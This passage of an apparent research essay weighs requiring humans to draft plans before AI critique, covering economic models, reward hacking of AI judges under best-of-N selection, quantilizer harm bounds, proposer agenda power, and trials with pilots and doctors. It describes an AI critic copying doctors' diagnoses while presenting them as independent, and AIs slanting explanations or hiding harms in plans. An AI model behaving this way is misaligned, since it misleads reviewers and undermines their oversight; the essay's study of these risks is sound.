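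The bell curve is doubtful at the extremes. It implies that with enough attempts somebody will write a plan of any quality. But if the AI is ahead because it remembers all 20 pages of a briefing and people do not, more human drafts may never catch up, while a critic who points out the forgotten line could fix the problem in one round. The calculations therefore suggest writing a few varied drafts and criticising them well. With that approach, the loss of quality from requiring a human draft depends mainly on how much a round of critique improves a plan, which the calculations can only assume.

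### What economists say about assistant-only AI

A rule that people must write the first draft keeps AI in an assisting role. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023, later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*), Ide and Talamàs work out what a whole economy would lose and gain from such a restriction.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people take on jobs and ask a more knowledgeable colleague when they get stuck, and each request uses some of the colleague's time. An autonomous AI can take on jobs itself or help people who are stuck, while a non-autonomous AI can only help. Ide and Talamàs also assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

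Total output is strictly higher with autonomous AI. If every job needs a person to take it on, the remaining computing power sits idle once everyone who wants help has it. The proof shows that this lowers output, but not by how much in general, because the loss depends on how much computing power goes unused and how good the AI is.

The least knowledgeable people nonetheless earn more when AI can only assist. In one of the paper's illustrations, an AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, and each request for help takes half of a helper's available time. With the AI's help, someone who can solve nothing alone completes 0.85 of a job on average. An autonomous AI could complete 0.85 of a job by itself, so its owner charges that much for its time. It can help two such people at once, so each pays half of that and keeps the other 0.425. If the AI can only assist, there is more of it than anyone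 can use, so its price falls to zero and each person keeps the whole 0.85.

The most knowledgeable people generally earn more when AI is autonomous, because they can give it routine work and spend their time on hard cases. Owners of computing power also gain from autonomy, since their machines earn nothing when AI can only assist. Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulators face a trade-off between output and equality. A rule that looks like a safety measure may therefore also transfer income to less skilled workers, and people may support or oppose it for that reason.

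Human drafting differs from their restriction because their assistant supplies the answer when a worker is stuck, whereas a critic examines a plan that the worker believes is finished. A critic might help less, because it leaves the worker to find the solution, or more, because it catches mistakes that the worker would never have asked about. The result on output probably carries over, since human drafting also requires a person's time for every plan. The result on wages is less certain to carry over, because a novice who has to write a complete draft before she gets any help may gain much less than one who can ask for the answer.

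Ide and Talamàs also leave out the time spent checking an autonomous AI's work and repairing the damage when it is wrong. In their model, a job either succeeds or produces nothing. Where reviewing a plan takes nearly as long as drafting one, requiring a human draft could reduce output far less than their model implies, or not at all.

They hold each person's knowledge fixed as well. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so an economy that gives such work to machines will later run short of people who can check the machines. If they are right, some of the time people spend drafting today will make later reviews faster and better. It would be hard to justify a human draft of every plan on those grounds, though. Pilots keep up their skills in simulators, and Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI-driven practice to shorten the time it takes to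 master a field.

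## What protection does human authorship offer?

A slower and weaker plan can still be the better choice if it is less likely to do serious harm. There are four arguments for expecting this of human plans. People write a few drafts rather than thousands, so they are unlikely to produce one that looks good only because its judge made a mistake. A person who drafts her own plan doesn't have to either accept someone else's or go without. She has already thought about the plan's assumptions, and everyone knows who is responsible for it.

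The argument from small numbers of drafts includes a mathematical limit on the harm, which is useful only if people rarely write harmful plans. The other three arguments are weaker when a reviewer has the time and knowledge to change an AI's plan. A worse plan can also kill people, sometimes more than the protection saves.

### Plans that exploit their judge

Every judge of plans makes mistakes. When an AI writes one plan, a given mistake matters only if that plan triggers it. When the AI writes 10,000 and the judge picks the one with the highest score, the judge has probably overrated the winner. Selection pressure is the amount of searching done to find a plan that scores well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares its effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the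 item's value.

They prove that, for several common ways of picking high-scoring drafts, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as the search intensifies. The pattern depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that a judge who overrates every draft by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so more searching does no damage. More searching is dangerous when the judge overrates one kind of bad draft.

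*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a simulated robot arm that had to handle objects without touching obstacles or people's hands. An AI proposed several short movements at a time, and a second program, the judge, predicted the outcome of each and picked the best. The researchers gave the judge deliberate faults, such as misplacing objects by about ten centimetres. In one test, the judge rejected every movement it predicted would be unsafe. It still picked unsafe movements in 95 decisions when it had five candidates, and in 161 when it had 75. It had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no rule based on its own predictions could have caught them.

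Searching still helped on average. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of fault, safety violations fell from 10.3 per cent of runs with one candidate to 9.1 per cent with 75. With a perfect judge they fell to 4.5 per cent, so the faults removed about four-fifths of the safety gain. Some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40 per cent of runs with five candidates to 80 per cent with 50. However, Khattar and colleagues singled out this task because it showed the effect strongly, and they ran it only ten times at each setting.

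A person who writes one plan, or five, applies very little selection pressure. An AI planner may apply a great deal, both by writing hundreds of plans per problem, as some tools did in DASH-2, and because its developers may have trained it on judges' scores. Wahi notes that picking among drafts can return only what the source already produces, whereas training can make an extremely rare behaviour common. In one case Wahi reports, changing an AI's instructions raised the share of its explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The AI had picked up vocabulary the judge favoured but was no more precise at finding defects.

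People also write to please their judges, for example in grant applications. But they get few attempts and cannot test thousands of variants on the reviewer first.

### A limit on the harm from choosing

Suppose that a fraction p of the drafts people write for some kind of problem carry a hidden serious harm, and that a chooser picks one of N drafts. The chooser can pick a harmful draft only if there is at least one among them, and the chance of that is at most N times p:

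Chance of choosing a harmful plan ≤ N × p

In the earlier calculation, people needed 27 drafts to match an AI whose average plan was two standard deviations better. If one human draft in 10,000 contains a serious hidden harm, the chance that the draft chosen from 27 contains one is at most 0.27 per cent, however bad the chooser is. A good chooser will bring the chance below 0.01 per cent, and one whose mistakes are unrelated to the harm will leave it at 0.01 per cent. The chance gets close to 0.27 per cent only if the chooser picks a harmful draft whenever there is one, out of malice or because of an unlucky blind spot.

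The limit becomes less useful as people write more drafts. It is 4.5 per cent with 450 drafts and reaches 100 per cent with 10,000, at which point it rules nothing out. The argument therefore offers no protection to people who write 18,000 drafts to make up for a poor critic.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for AI systems on a similar limit. Her quantilizers take the actions that a trusted source might produce, such as those a person would be likely to choose, rank them by score, and pick at random from the top share instead of simply taking the highest-scoring action. According to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10 per cent leads to at most 10 times the expected harm of relying on the source alone, and picking from the top 1 per cent to at most 100 times. This limit includes harm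 that the score leaves out, and it covers how severe the harm is as well as how likely.

Choosing the best of 27 drafts makes any given plan at most 27 times as likely as it was in a single draft. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top twenty-seventh of all possible drafts has the same limit, and Taylor showed that no other method with that limit does better. On the earlier bell-curve assumptions, the quantilizer's plans would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the human mean, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. But to come close to a quantilizer, people would have to write something like 270 drafts and pick one of the ten best at random, which is a lot of extra work for a gain of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

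Adding some randomness to the choice can also make up for some of a judge's faults. Khattar and colleagues had the robot's judge pick one of its 75 candidates at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the top one. For one of the judge's faults, violations fell from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent of runs, and for another the improvement was smaller.

### What the limit assumes

The limit holds only if the chooser has no part in writing the plans. A critic that can talk to the writers may change what they write, and a persuasive enough critic can undo the limit. Under human drafting, people also revise their plans after the critique, and the limit covers only their original drafts.

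It also needs a value for p, and 1 in 10,000 is only an example. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than that, someone would have to follow about 30,000 human plans and find no serious harm in any of them. The rate will also vary, because a tired planner working outside her speciality may write harmful plans far more often than on a normal day.

Small chances of harm add up over many decisions. An organisation that chose among 27 drafts 1,000 times a year could expect up to 2.7 harmful plans a year, compared with 0.1 if it always took a single draft. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. It also lists situations where the source's ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results.

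Training an AI to write the drafts that people would write could save human work, but it may not give the same protection. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that the people it copies would never take, so it gives each of them some small probability. A second AI that searches for high scores while staying close to the imitator can then exploit those actions. Suppose people would never cut off a hospital's power to meet a savings target, but an imitator writes such a plan once in 1,000 drafts. The chance of choosing such a plan from 27 of the imitator's drafts is then at most 2.7 per cent, compared with zero if people wrote all 27.

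Cohen and colleagues prove their result for an idealised imitator, and find that giving it more human data barely helps. When they retrained a real language model under a similar constraint, the model exploited the imitator's failure to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but do not yet have the tools to test one.

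None of this shows that p is small. People write harmful plans through ignorance, haste and sometimes malice, and if one draft in 100 is harmful, the limit for 27 drafts is 27 per cent. The same limit applies to an AI's plans, with the AI's rate in place of p. So the case for human drafts depends on people having the lower rate, and their main advantage is experience. Courts, hospitals and armies have had a long time to learn how human plans go wrong. One person's blind spot also affects mostly her own plans, whereas a fault in a popular AI planner can appear in thousands of plans on the same day.

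### When the worse plan costs lives

Requiring humans to draft plans can protect people from hidden harms and still cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose human plans for an operation lead to two avoidable deaths per 1,000 patients and AI plans lead to one. Requiring a human draft then leads to one more avoidable death per 1,000 patients, so it makes patients safer overall only if it prevents more than one death per 1,000 from hidden harms.

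Suppose that, hidden harms aside, each human plan loses an average of 0.001 more lives than an AI plan would. If a hidden harm would kill one patient, human drafting saves lives overall only if that harm occurs more often in AI plans by over 1 in 1,000. If the plan is for a city's water supply and a hidden harm would kill 1,000 people, the difference need only exceed one in a million. Human drafting is therefore hard to defend as a safety measure for routine treatment, where a better planner saves lives every week and a hospital can count the deaths. It is easier to defend where one plan could do enormous damage, partly because nobody can wait for death statistics before deciding who should draft it.

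The limited medical evidence supports the same conclusion. Bergamaschi and colleagues reported that AI models made fewer major errors than unaided physicians. If that gap is real, having physicians plan alone adds about one major error per hundred plans. An AI critic might remove many of those errors, particularly omissions, so human drafting could reduce safety much less than using no AI at all.

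### The power to make the offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power a proposer gains when others can only accept or refuse. One of their examples is school spending in Oregon, where a school board needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal maximum. If the voters refused, spending fell back to that maximum, which the law calculated from a figure for 1916.

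If all possible plans were points on a line, doing nothing might be at 0, the decider's favorite plan at 4, and the proposer's favorite at 10. The decider accepts any plan from 0 to 8, because each is at least as close to 4 as doing nothing is. The proposer therefore offers 8, and the decider accepts, although she is no better off than if nothing had happened. If she makes the proposal herself, she gets 4.

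| What happens if she refuses | Plans she will accept | Proposer's offer | Her own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4 |
| −2 | −2 to 10 | 10 | 4 |

The proposer gets more as the fallback gets worse, and with a fallback of −2 it gets everything it wants. This is a problem for AI drafting because AI planners are most useful in emergencies, when refusing a plan may mean having none. A crew drifting towards rocks, for example, will accept almost any plan. Keeping an acceptable fallback ready, such as last year's plan, would reduce the proposer's power. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, oddly, that most voters may do better if the board can impose some tax without asking them, because rejecting its proposal would then no longer leave them without schools.

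A proposer can have this effect without being dishonest. Romer and Rosenthal's typical proposer is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community. A medical AI trained to be thorough could be in a similar position. If refusing its plan would leave a patient untreated for another day, a physician may accept more tests than she would have ordered herself.

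But a reviewer can usually amend a plan. If she can change 8 to 4 before accepting it, the proposer's advantage disappears. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) model lawmaking in which the minority party has a right to amend the majority's proposal. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the original model "puts enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. That model assumes a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what the voters want.

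Lupia (1992) studied voters who are unsure what the proposer wants and know the status quo better than the proposal. Their position is closer to that of someone reviewing an AI's plan. Lupia's model also allows for endorsements that voters can believe, and a reviewer might use a second AI's endorsement in the same way if she had good reason to trust that AI.

Amending a plan only helps if the reviewer can see that it is at 8 and knows how to write one at 4. This may be easy for a drug dose. In an air operation, changing one route can upset the refuelling times of several other aircraft, so amending the plan may mean redoing it. If she has no time for that, she can again only accept or reject the plan.

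### What an author knows

A finished plan seldom records the options its author rejected. An anaesthetist who writes her own plan for a patient with asthma knows which drugs she considered, what she expected each to do and which facts about him she relied on. A reviewer who reads "ketamine" in the plan has to reconstruct that reasoning, and may not notice that there was a choice.

Knowing the reasons behind a plan matters most when something changes. If the author chose a drug partly because the patient's blood volume was low, she knows to reconsider it after a transfusion. In DASH-2, someone who had picked the infrared sensor herself would at least have had a chance to think about the clouds.

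However, people can also come to understand a plan by reviewing it. An author may not understand her own plan if she copied last month's, or forgot part of the briefing, as many of the human planners in DASH-3 did. Authors also tend to read what they meant to write, which is one reason they ask colleagues to check their work. An AI can attach a list of its assumptions and rejected options to every plan, which few busy people would do.

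In the earlier example, the author spends 24 minutes on her plan and the reviewer spends five, so the author may know more because she spent longer on it. A reviewer who spent 24 minutes testing the AI's assumptions might know the plan just as well. On this view, human drafting is mainly a way to make people put in the time, since it is hard to write a plan without thinking about it and easy to click "approve". Writing first might also change how people think, for example by making pilots reason more about uncertainty, but only experiments can settle that.

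### Who answers for the plan

If a human draft leads to disaster, investigators can ask its author why she made those choices. If an AI wrote the plan, the developer, the hospital that bought the system, the person who described the problem to it and the person who approved the result can all blame one another. Clear responsibility makes plans safer because people take more care when they expect to be questioned, and because honest answers help others avoid the same mistake.

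An organisation can also make the reviewer responsible. Senior engineers sign drawings that junior colleagues made, and newspaper editors answer for articles that reporters wrote. Their signatures are worth something because they have the time, the knowledge and the authority to reject the work. A reviewer who has to approve 12 AI plans an hour may have the authority but not the time or the knowledge. Blaming her when a plan fails would then make her a scapegoat without making the plans safer.

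Clear responsibility for a plan may push its human author to accept whatever an AI critic suggests, even when the author's own judgement is better. If a surgeon overrules a critic's objection to her draft and the critic turns out to be right, she will have a great deal to explain, whereas few people will criticise her for following its advice.

### Mistaken AIs and AIs with different aims

An AI can write a harmful plan because it is wrong about the world or because it is pursuing a goal its users do not want. Selection pressure is a problem in both cases. The robot's judge in Khattar and colleagues' experiment had no harmful goal, but errors about where objects were led it to pick more unsafe movements.

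The N × p limit greatly overstates the risk from a critic that is merely mistaken. In that experiment, 15 times as many candidates led to only 1.7 times as many unsafe choices. The limit is most useful against a critic that deliberately favors the harmful draft, because it holds even in that case.

The power to make the offer matters only if the AI's aims differ from the decider's, but even a mild difference, such as a preference for thoroughness, is enough. An AI that shares her aims but estimates badly might propose 5 one day and 3 the next, whereas one that aims for 10 will push in that direction every time and get closer to the most she will tolerate as it learns her limit.

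Understanding the plan and being clearly responsible for it both help with honest mistakes. If the AI's aims differ from those of the people it plans for, an author's understanding becomes more valuable, because a reviewer has to reconstruct the plan's reasons from an explanation the AI wrote and may have slanted. Responsibility becomes less useful, because the prospect of an inquiry makes the reviewer more careful but may not affect the AI. If the AI has hidden the harm well enough, even a very careful reviewer will approve the plan.

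## What happens in experiments that change who proposes first?

Researchers have tested whether it matters if the human or the computer goes first in experiments with airline pilots and doctors. Pilots who drew their own routes were less likely to choose a risky one that the computer favoured, but more likely to waste fuel. Doctors scored about the same overall whether they saw an AI's answer before or after writing their own. When the doctors went first, the AI often repeated their diagnoses instead of working out its own.

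Both experiments were small, and the difference in how often pilots chose the risky route could be due to chance. Three other recent studies tested parts of the process, such as an AI critic in working clinics, but did not vary who proposed first.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planner

Airline crews often have to change their route in the air, for example when a storm has not moved as forecast. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested a computer aid for this task on 30 professional pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

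- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points on a weather map. The computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer also displayed a route of its own at the start, which avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The pilot could accept it, ask for another or sketch one.

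The sketching version resembles human drafting with a very limited critic. The computer showed pilots the cost of their routes, but unlike ATTENDING, which critiqued anaesthetists' plans, it never pointed out problems or suggested alternatives.

After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases. In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route, and all 30 pilots went north of it. In each of the other two versions, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed further away. The difference was statistically significant, but Layton and colleagues considered all the routes reasonable. The sketchers were more cautious, but their choices were not necessarily better, and two of them left the original route too late and burned extra fuel.

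The disadvantage of sketching was clearer in Case 2. Pilots flying from Oakland to Joliet could pass a storm on either side, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 3 per cent more fuel and eight more minutes. Three sketchers never opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for routes.

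### When the computer suggested a poor route

The researchers designed Case 3 to expose the computer's brittleness. Storms were scattered widely between Cheyenne and San Antonio. The computer treated the forecast as certain, and when told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown and merged. A western route was safer, and the computer would suggest it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

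| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 |

This is the best-known kind of evidence for having people draft first, and it is weak. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices. If the version made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 1 and 4 would still occur about 30 per cent of the time. They would have needed about 32 pilots per version to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of that size. A repeat of the study added 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who help plan flights from the ground, but the evidence still comes from fewer than 60 people.

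Sketching also led to some bad plans. One sketcher flew east around the entire storm and burned 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Two others each made six attempts at a route before settling on one, which would matter if time were short.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask for routes. Over-reliance, meaning that people accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, therefore does not fully explain their choices. Several of them produced a western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence in its last third. They then went back to the computer's route without questioning the weather around it as closely, treating it as the default. One pilot who chose the computer's route said afterwards that he would have preferred the western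 one.

These pilots looked at alternatives but judged them more harshly than the plan they already had. This suggests that looking at alternatives isn't enough to keep reviewers safe.

### Why sketching made pilots think about the forecast

Layton and colleagues attribute the sketchers' caution to what sketching made them look at. In Case 1, a sketcher partway along his route had to decide whether to keep flying north of the storm or start turning towards his destination. He zoomed in to choose the next leg and saw that the shorter option passed close to the forecast storm, which made him wonder what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted.

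Pilots who received a complete route had no such decision to make. Most looked at it on the national map, saw that it was clear of the storm, and checked the fuel and arrival time. Even the researchers, who had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, did not notice that this applied to their own Case 1 until they saw the results.

According to this explanation, drafting helps when it forces the planner to look at the right information at the right moment, but it can just as easily direct her attention to the wrong information. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route in Case 3 built it leg by leg. He twice picked the next navigation point by looking at the storms nearby, and ended up between the two severe ones without ever comparing his route with a western one.

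Layton and colleagues therefore warn that keeping people involved does not by itself prevent poor plans, and they call the advice to avoid excessive automation "too simplistic". They suggest having the computer find the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to study the weather to choose between them. They also suggest that the computer warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing problem, which would make it a critic in the full sense. But they caution that pilots might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of them is poor.

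Order mattered less when there were few sensible routes. In Case 4, pilots could pass an isolated storm to the north or to the south. The southern route led away from the storm's drift but took three more minutes and about 2 per cent more fuel. Five pilots who sketched their own routes, five who could ask for routes and seven with the automatic version went north. The difference was not significant, and neither choice was clearly wrong. Some pilots cared more about the extra margin of safety.

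Whether sketching is worth the extra flying time depends on how often the computer's suggestion is poor. Suppose an airline changes the routes of 10,000 flights. On flights that resemble Case 2, sketching adds an average of 3.2 minutes, because four pilots in ten lose eight minutes. If ten of the flights resemble Case 3 and the rest resemble Case 2, sketching prevents three poor plans and adds about 530 hours of flying. If 1,000 resemble Case 3, it prevents 300 poor plans and adds 480 hours. These estimates assume that the rates in the small samples hold more widely, but they show why human drafting becomes harder to justify as a planner's failures become rarer, unless each failure could bring down an aircraft.

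### Doctors before and after an AI

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of who proposes first, using an AI that outperformed the people using it. They drew on early critiquing systems, including Miller's ATTENDING, and built their own by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps.

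In the AI-first group, 27 doctors read the AI's analysis before answering. In the doctor-first group, 43 doctors wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference works, then pasted them into the AI, read its analysis and revised their answers if they wished. In both groups the AI could also act as what Irandoust calls a comparative critic, by combining the doctor's diagnoses and its own in a table and commenting on each one.

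| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

These scores, which Everett and colleagues call diagnostic accuracy, are percentages of the points on a 19-point marking scheme that includes points for good reasoning. The AI's mean score, which is the fair comparison with the doctors' scores, was 87 per cent. The 90 per cent given in the abstract is apparently a rounded median. The AI's score was not significantly different from that of the doctors who used it.

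The 75 per cent is the doctor-first group's own score before they saw the AI's answers, not the score of a separate group. No group revised its answers without an AI, so some of the improvement from 75 to 82 per cent could come from taking a second look at the case. The improvement was large enough that the AI probably caused most of it.

The comparison between the two orders is more reliable, because the researchers assigned doctors to them at random. The AI-first group scored 3 percentage points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of doctors going first to 7.6 in favour of the AI going first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it was too small to detect a modest one. But the interval suggests that going first helped these doctors little, if at all.

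The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. A doctor would act on these answers, and the next steps are the closest thing in the trial to a plan. However, this was one of several secondary comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. The result would need to be repeated before a hospital changed its practice because of it.

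The doctor-first group still benefited from the AI's comments. After they read its analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Comments that help about four times as often as they harm are worth having, but the harm matters because a doctor who had the right answer may end up treating a patient for the wrong disease.

Letting the AI go first saved little time. Doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the doctor did. The difference was not significant. It was also much smaller than in the earlier planning example (6 versus 24 minutes), probably because doctors in both groups had to write out their own answers instead of simply approving a finished document. The trial is therefore limited evidence about AI drafting, in which a busy reviewer may only read the plan and sign it.

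### The AI copied the doctors

While running the sessions, a researcher noticed that the AI did not seem to be working independently when doctors went first. It was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but the text it received already included those answers.

Everett and colleagues checked this afterwards on 29 cases from each group. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases. When the AI went first, only one of its 29 lists (3 per cent) included all three diagnoses that a doctor had reached separately. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52 per cent when the doctor went first and 24 per cent when the AI did.

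The check was small, covered only two of the six patients, and was not in the trial's original plan. The AI also listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the doctor's and add two of its own. But the difference in diagnoses is too large to be due to chance in 58 cases. It also fits earlier findings, cited by Everett and colleagues, that language models tend to agree with their users.

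Copying is a serious fault in a critic because a doctor who has missed the right diagnosis may see her own three on the AI's list and take this as independent confirmation. She would know to discount a colleague's agreement if he had read her notes first, but the AI presented its list as its own work. In about 10 per cent of the doctor-first cases, the AI also failed to show the table comparing the two analyses, which might have drawn attention to any disagreement.

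Researchers recommend that people draft first because those who see an AI's plan first may stick too closely to it. But the AI may then stick too closely to the human draft, so this order can replace one bias with another.

The second bias looks easier to fix. A hospital could run the AI on the case before giving it the doctor's answers, rather than telling it to ignore them. The hospital could save the result and show it to the doctor only after she has written her own answers, and a separate step could then compare the two. The AI might still soften its objections during that comparison, but it could no longer copy the doctor's diagnoses into its own list. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

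### An AI critic in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, already uses an AI critic to check what humans draft. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The officers type their notes as usual, and a program called AI Consult checks them using a language model from OpenAI. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on an earlier study of the program, says it gives recommendations at key points during a visit. The program shows a red alert when it classifies something in the notes as wrong or potentially harmful.

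Michigan Public (2026) reports on an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound, which can be a sign of a defect present from birth. Njeri, the clinical officer who saw him, said that on any other day she would have missed it and sent him home. She credited the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in a randomised trial at 16 clinics. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with it and 51 without it, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, they found that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically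 significant. The true effect could be anything from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase.

The notes improved more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinical officer had used AI Consult. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were about 70 per cent higher. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI critic cost about four US cents per patient.

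NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre whose members worked on the trial, announced the results under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The headline fairly summarises the experts' ratings, but the evidence on specific treatments is less encouraging. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in whether clinical officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Officers using the AI identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes. Some of the improvement in the notes may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care.

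The clinical officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in about 20 per cent of these visits, partly in 57 per cent, and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts judged that the officers had good reason for their choice in 28 per cent.

This is the opposite of over-reliance. The clinical officers had already written a plan, and most kept at least part of it when the program objected, even though its objections were usually sound. Drafting first is supposed to keep people from accepting a machine's mistakes, but it may also make them less likely to correct their own. We cannot tell from the trial how much of this resistance came from drafting first, because the officers may also have been short of time or lacked the tests and drugs that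 the AI recommended. To find out, Penda would need a third group that received an AI plan before writing their own.

### Can prompts make people scrutinise an AI's plan?

If drafting works by making people think, something quicker might have the same effect. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of making people think about an AI-written plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw an AI's step-by-step plan and the draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans: an incorrect step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps.

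After a first look at the plan, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". All participants then gave feedback on the AI's work, which showed whether they had noticed the error.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. Their results only weakly support this. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans significantly less often than people who imagined a step failing, but not significantly less often than people who had no prompt. The question about failing steps may have led people to accept more faulty plans, perhaps by using up their attention, and the question about assumptions may have had no effect.

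The conclusion is even less certain after the researchers' own check, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants. In that analysis, people who had looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who had no prompt. Because the intervention appears best in one analysis and harmful in another, it is not yet ready for use in a hospital or a command centre.

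Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but doing both did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Managers who choose a review procedure based on what staff like could easily pick one that does not work.

In separate interviews with 12 people, five looked mainly at the finished draft and four read the plan first. Both exercises sent people back to steps they had skipped. One participant did not know where to start checking but, when asked about assumptions, realised that the AI had wrongly assumed it had access to some information. Roughly the same thing happened to the pilots who zoomed in on the map, so the idea behind such prompts is sound, though the numbers do not yet show that the prompts work.

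Everyone in this experiment reviewed an AI's plan, so we cannot tell from it whether they would have spotted more errors after writing their own. The results do show that adding a question to the screen is not a proven substitute for writing a plan first.

### Research proposals with an AI partner

Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI partners in *Beyond Better Ideas*. Thirty-five teams of students wrote one-page research proposals in language processing and machine learning, some with an AI's help and some without. Each team submitted a revised version a week later.

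Human reviewers scored the proposals written with AI 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale than those written without it, a negligible difference (95 per cent confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40). The comparison is rough, because only one of the 20 research questions went to teams of both kinds. Revision made a clearer difference, raising scores by an average of 0.18 points from the first version to the second. Teams with AI did not improve significantly more or less than the others.

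GPT-4.1, a 2025 model used as an AI judge, scored the proposals written with AI significantly higher than the rest, while the human reviewers gave the two groups the same average across all the ratings. The gap between the AI's preference and the humans' fell just short of statistical significance, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, human drafting has another problem, because an AI critic might push people towards the sort of plan an AI would write, even when human experts see no advantage in it.

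The study varied who the partner was, not the order in which they worked, so it does not show who should go first. It does suggest that a second round of work may matter more than who the partner is. The earlier calculations assumed that a round of critique and revision improves a draft by one standard deviation. The gain here was about half that, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because this one is measured against the variation in the teams' improvements, not in the proposals themselves.

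### What order changes

Only two of these five studies varied the point at which people saw the machine's proposal, and only one of those two used a machine that was clearly better than its users overall.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Was the AI better than the people? |
|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | Whether pilots sketched, requested or received routes | Better at saving fuel, worse at allowing for uncertain weather |
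| Everett and colleagues | Whether the doctor or the AI answered first | Yes, 87% against 75% on written cases |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Whether clinical officers had an AI critic | Not measured |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Questions that reviewers answered about an AI's plan | Not measured; the researchers planted errors |
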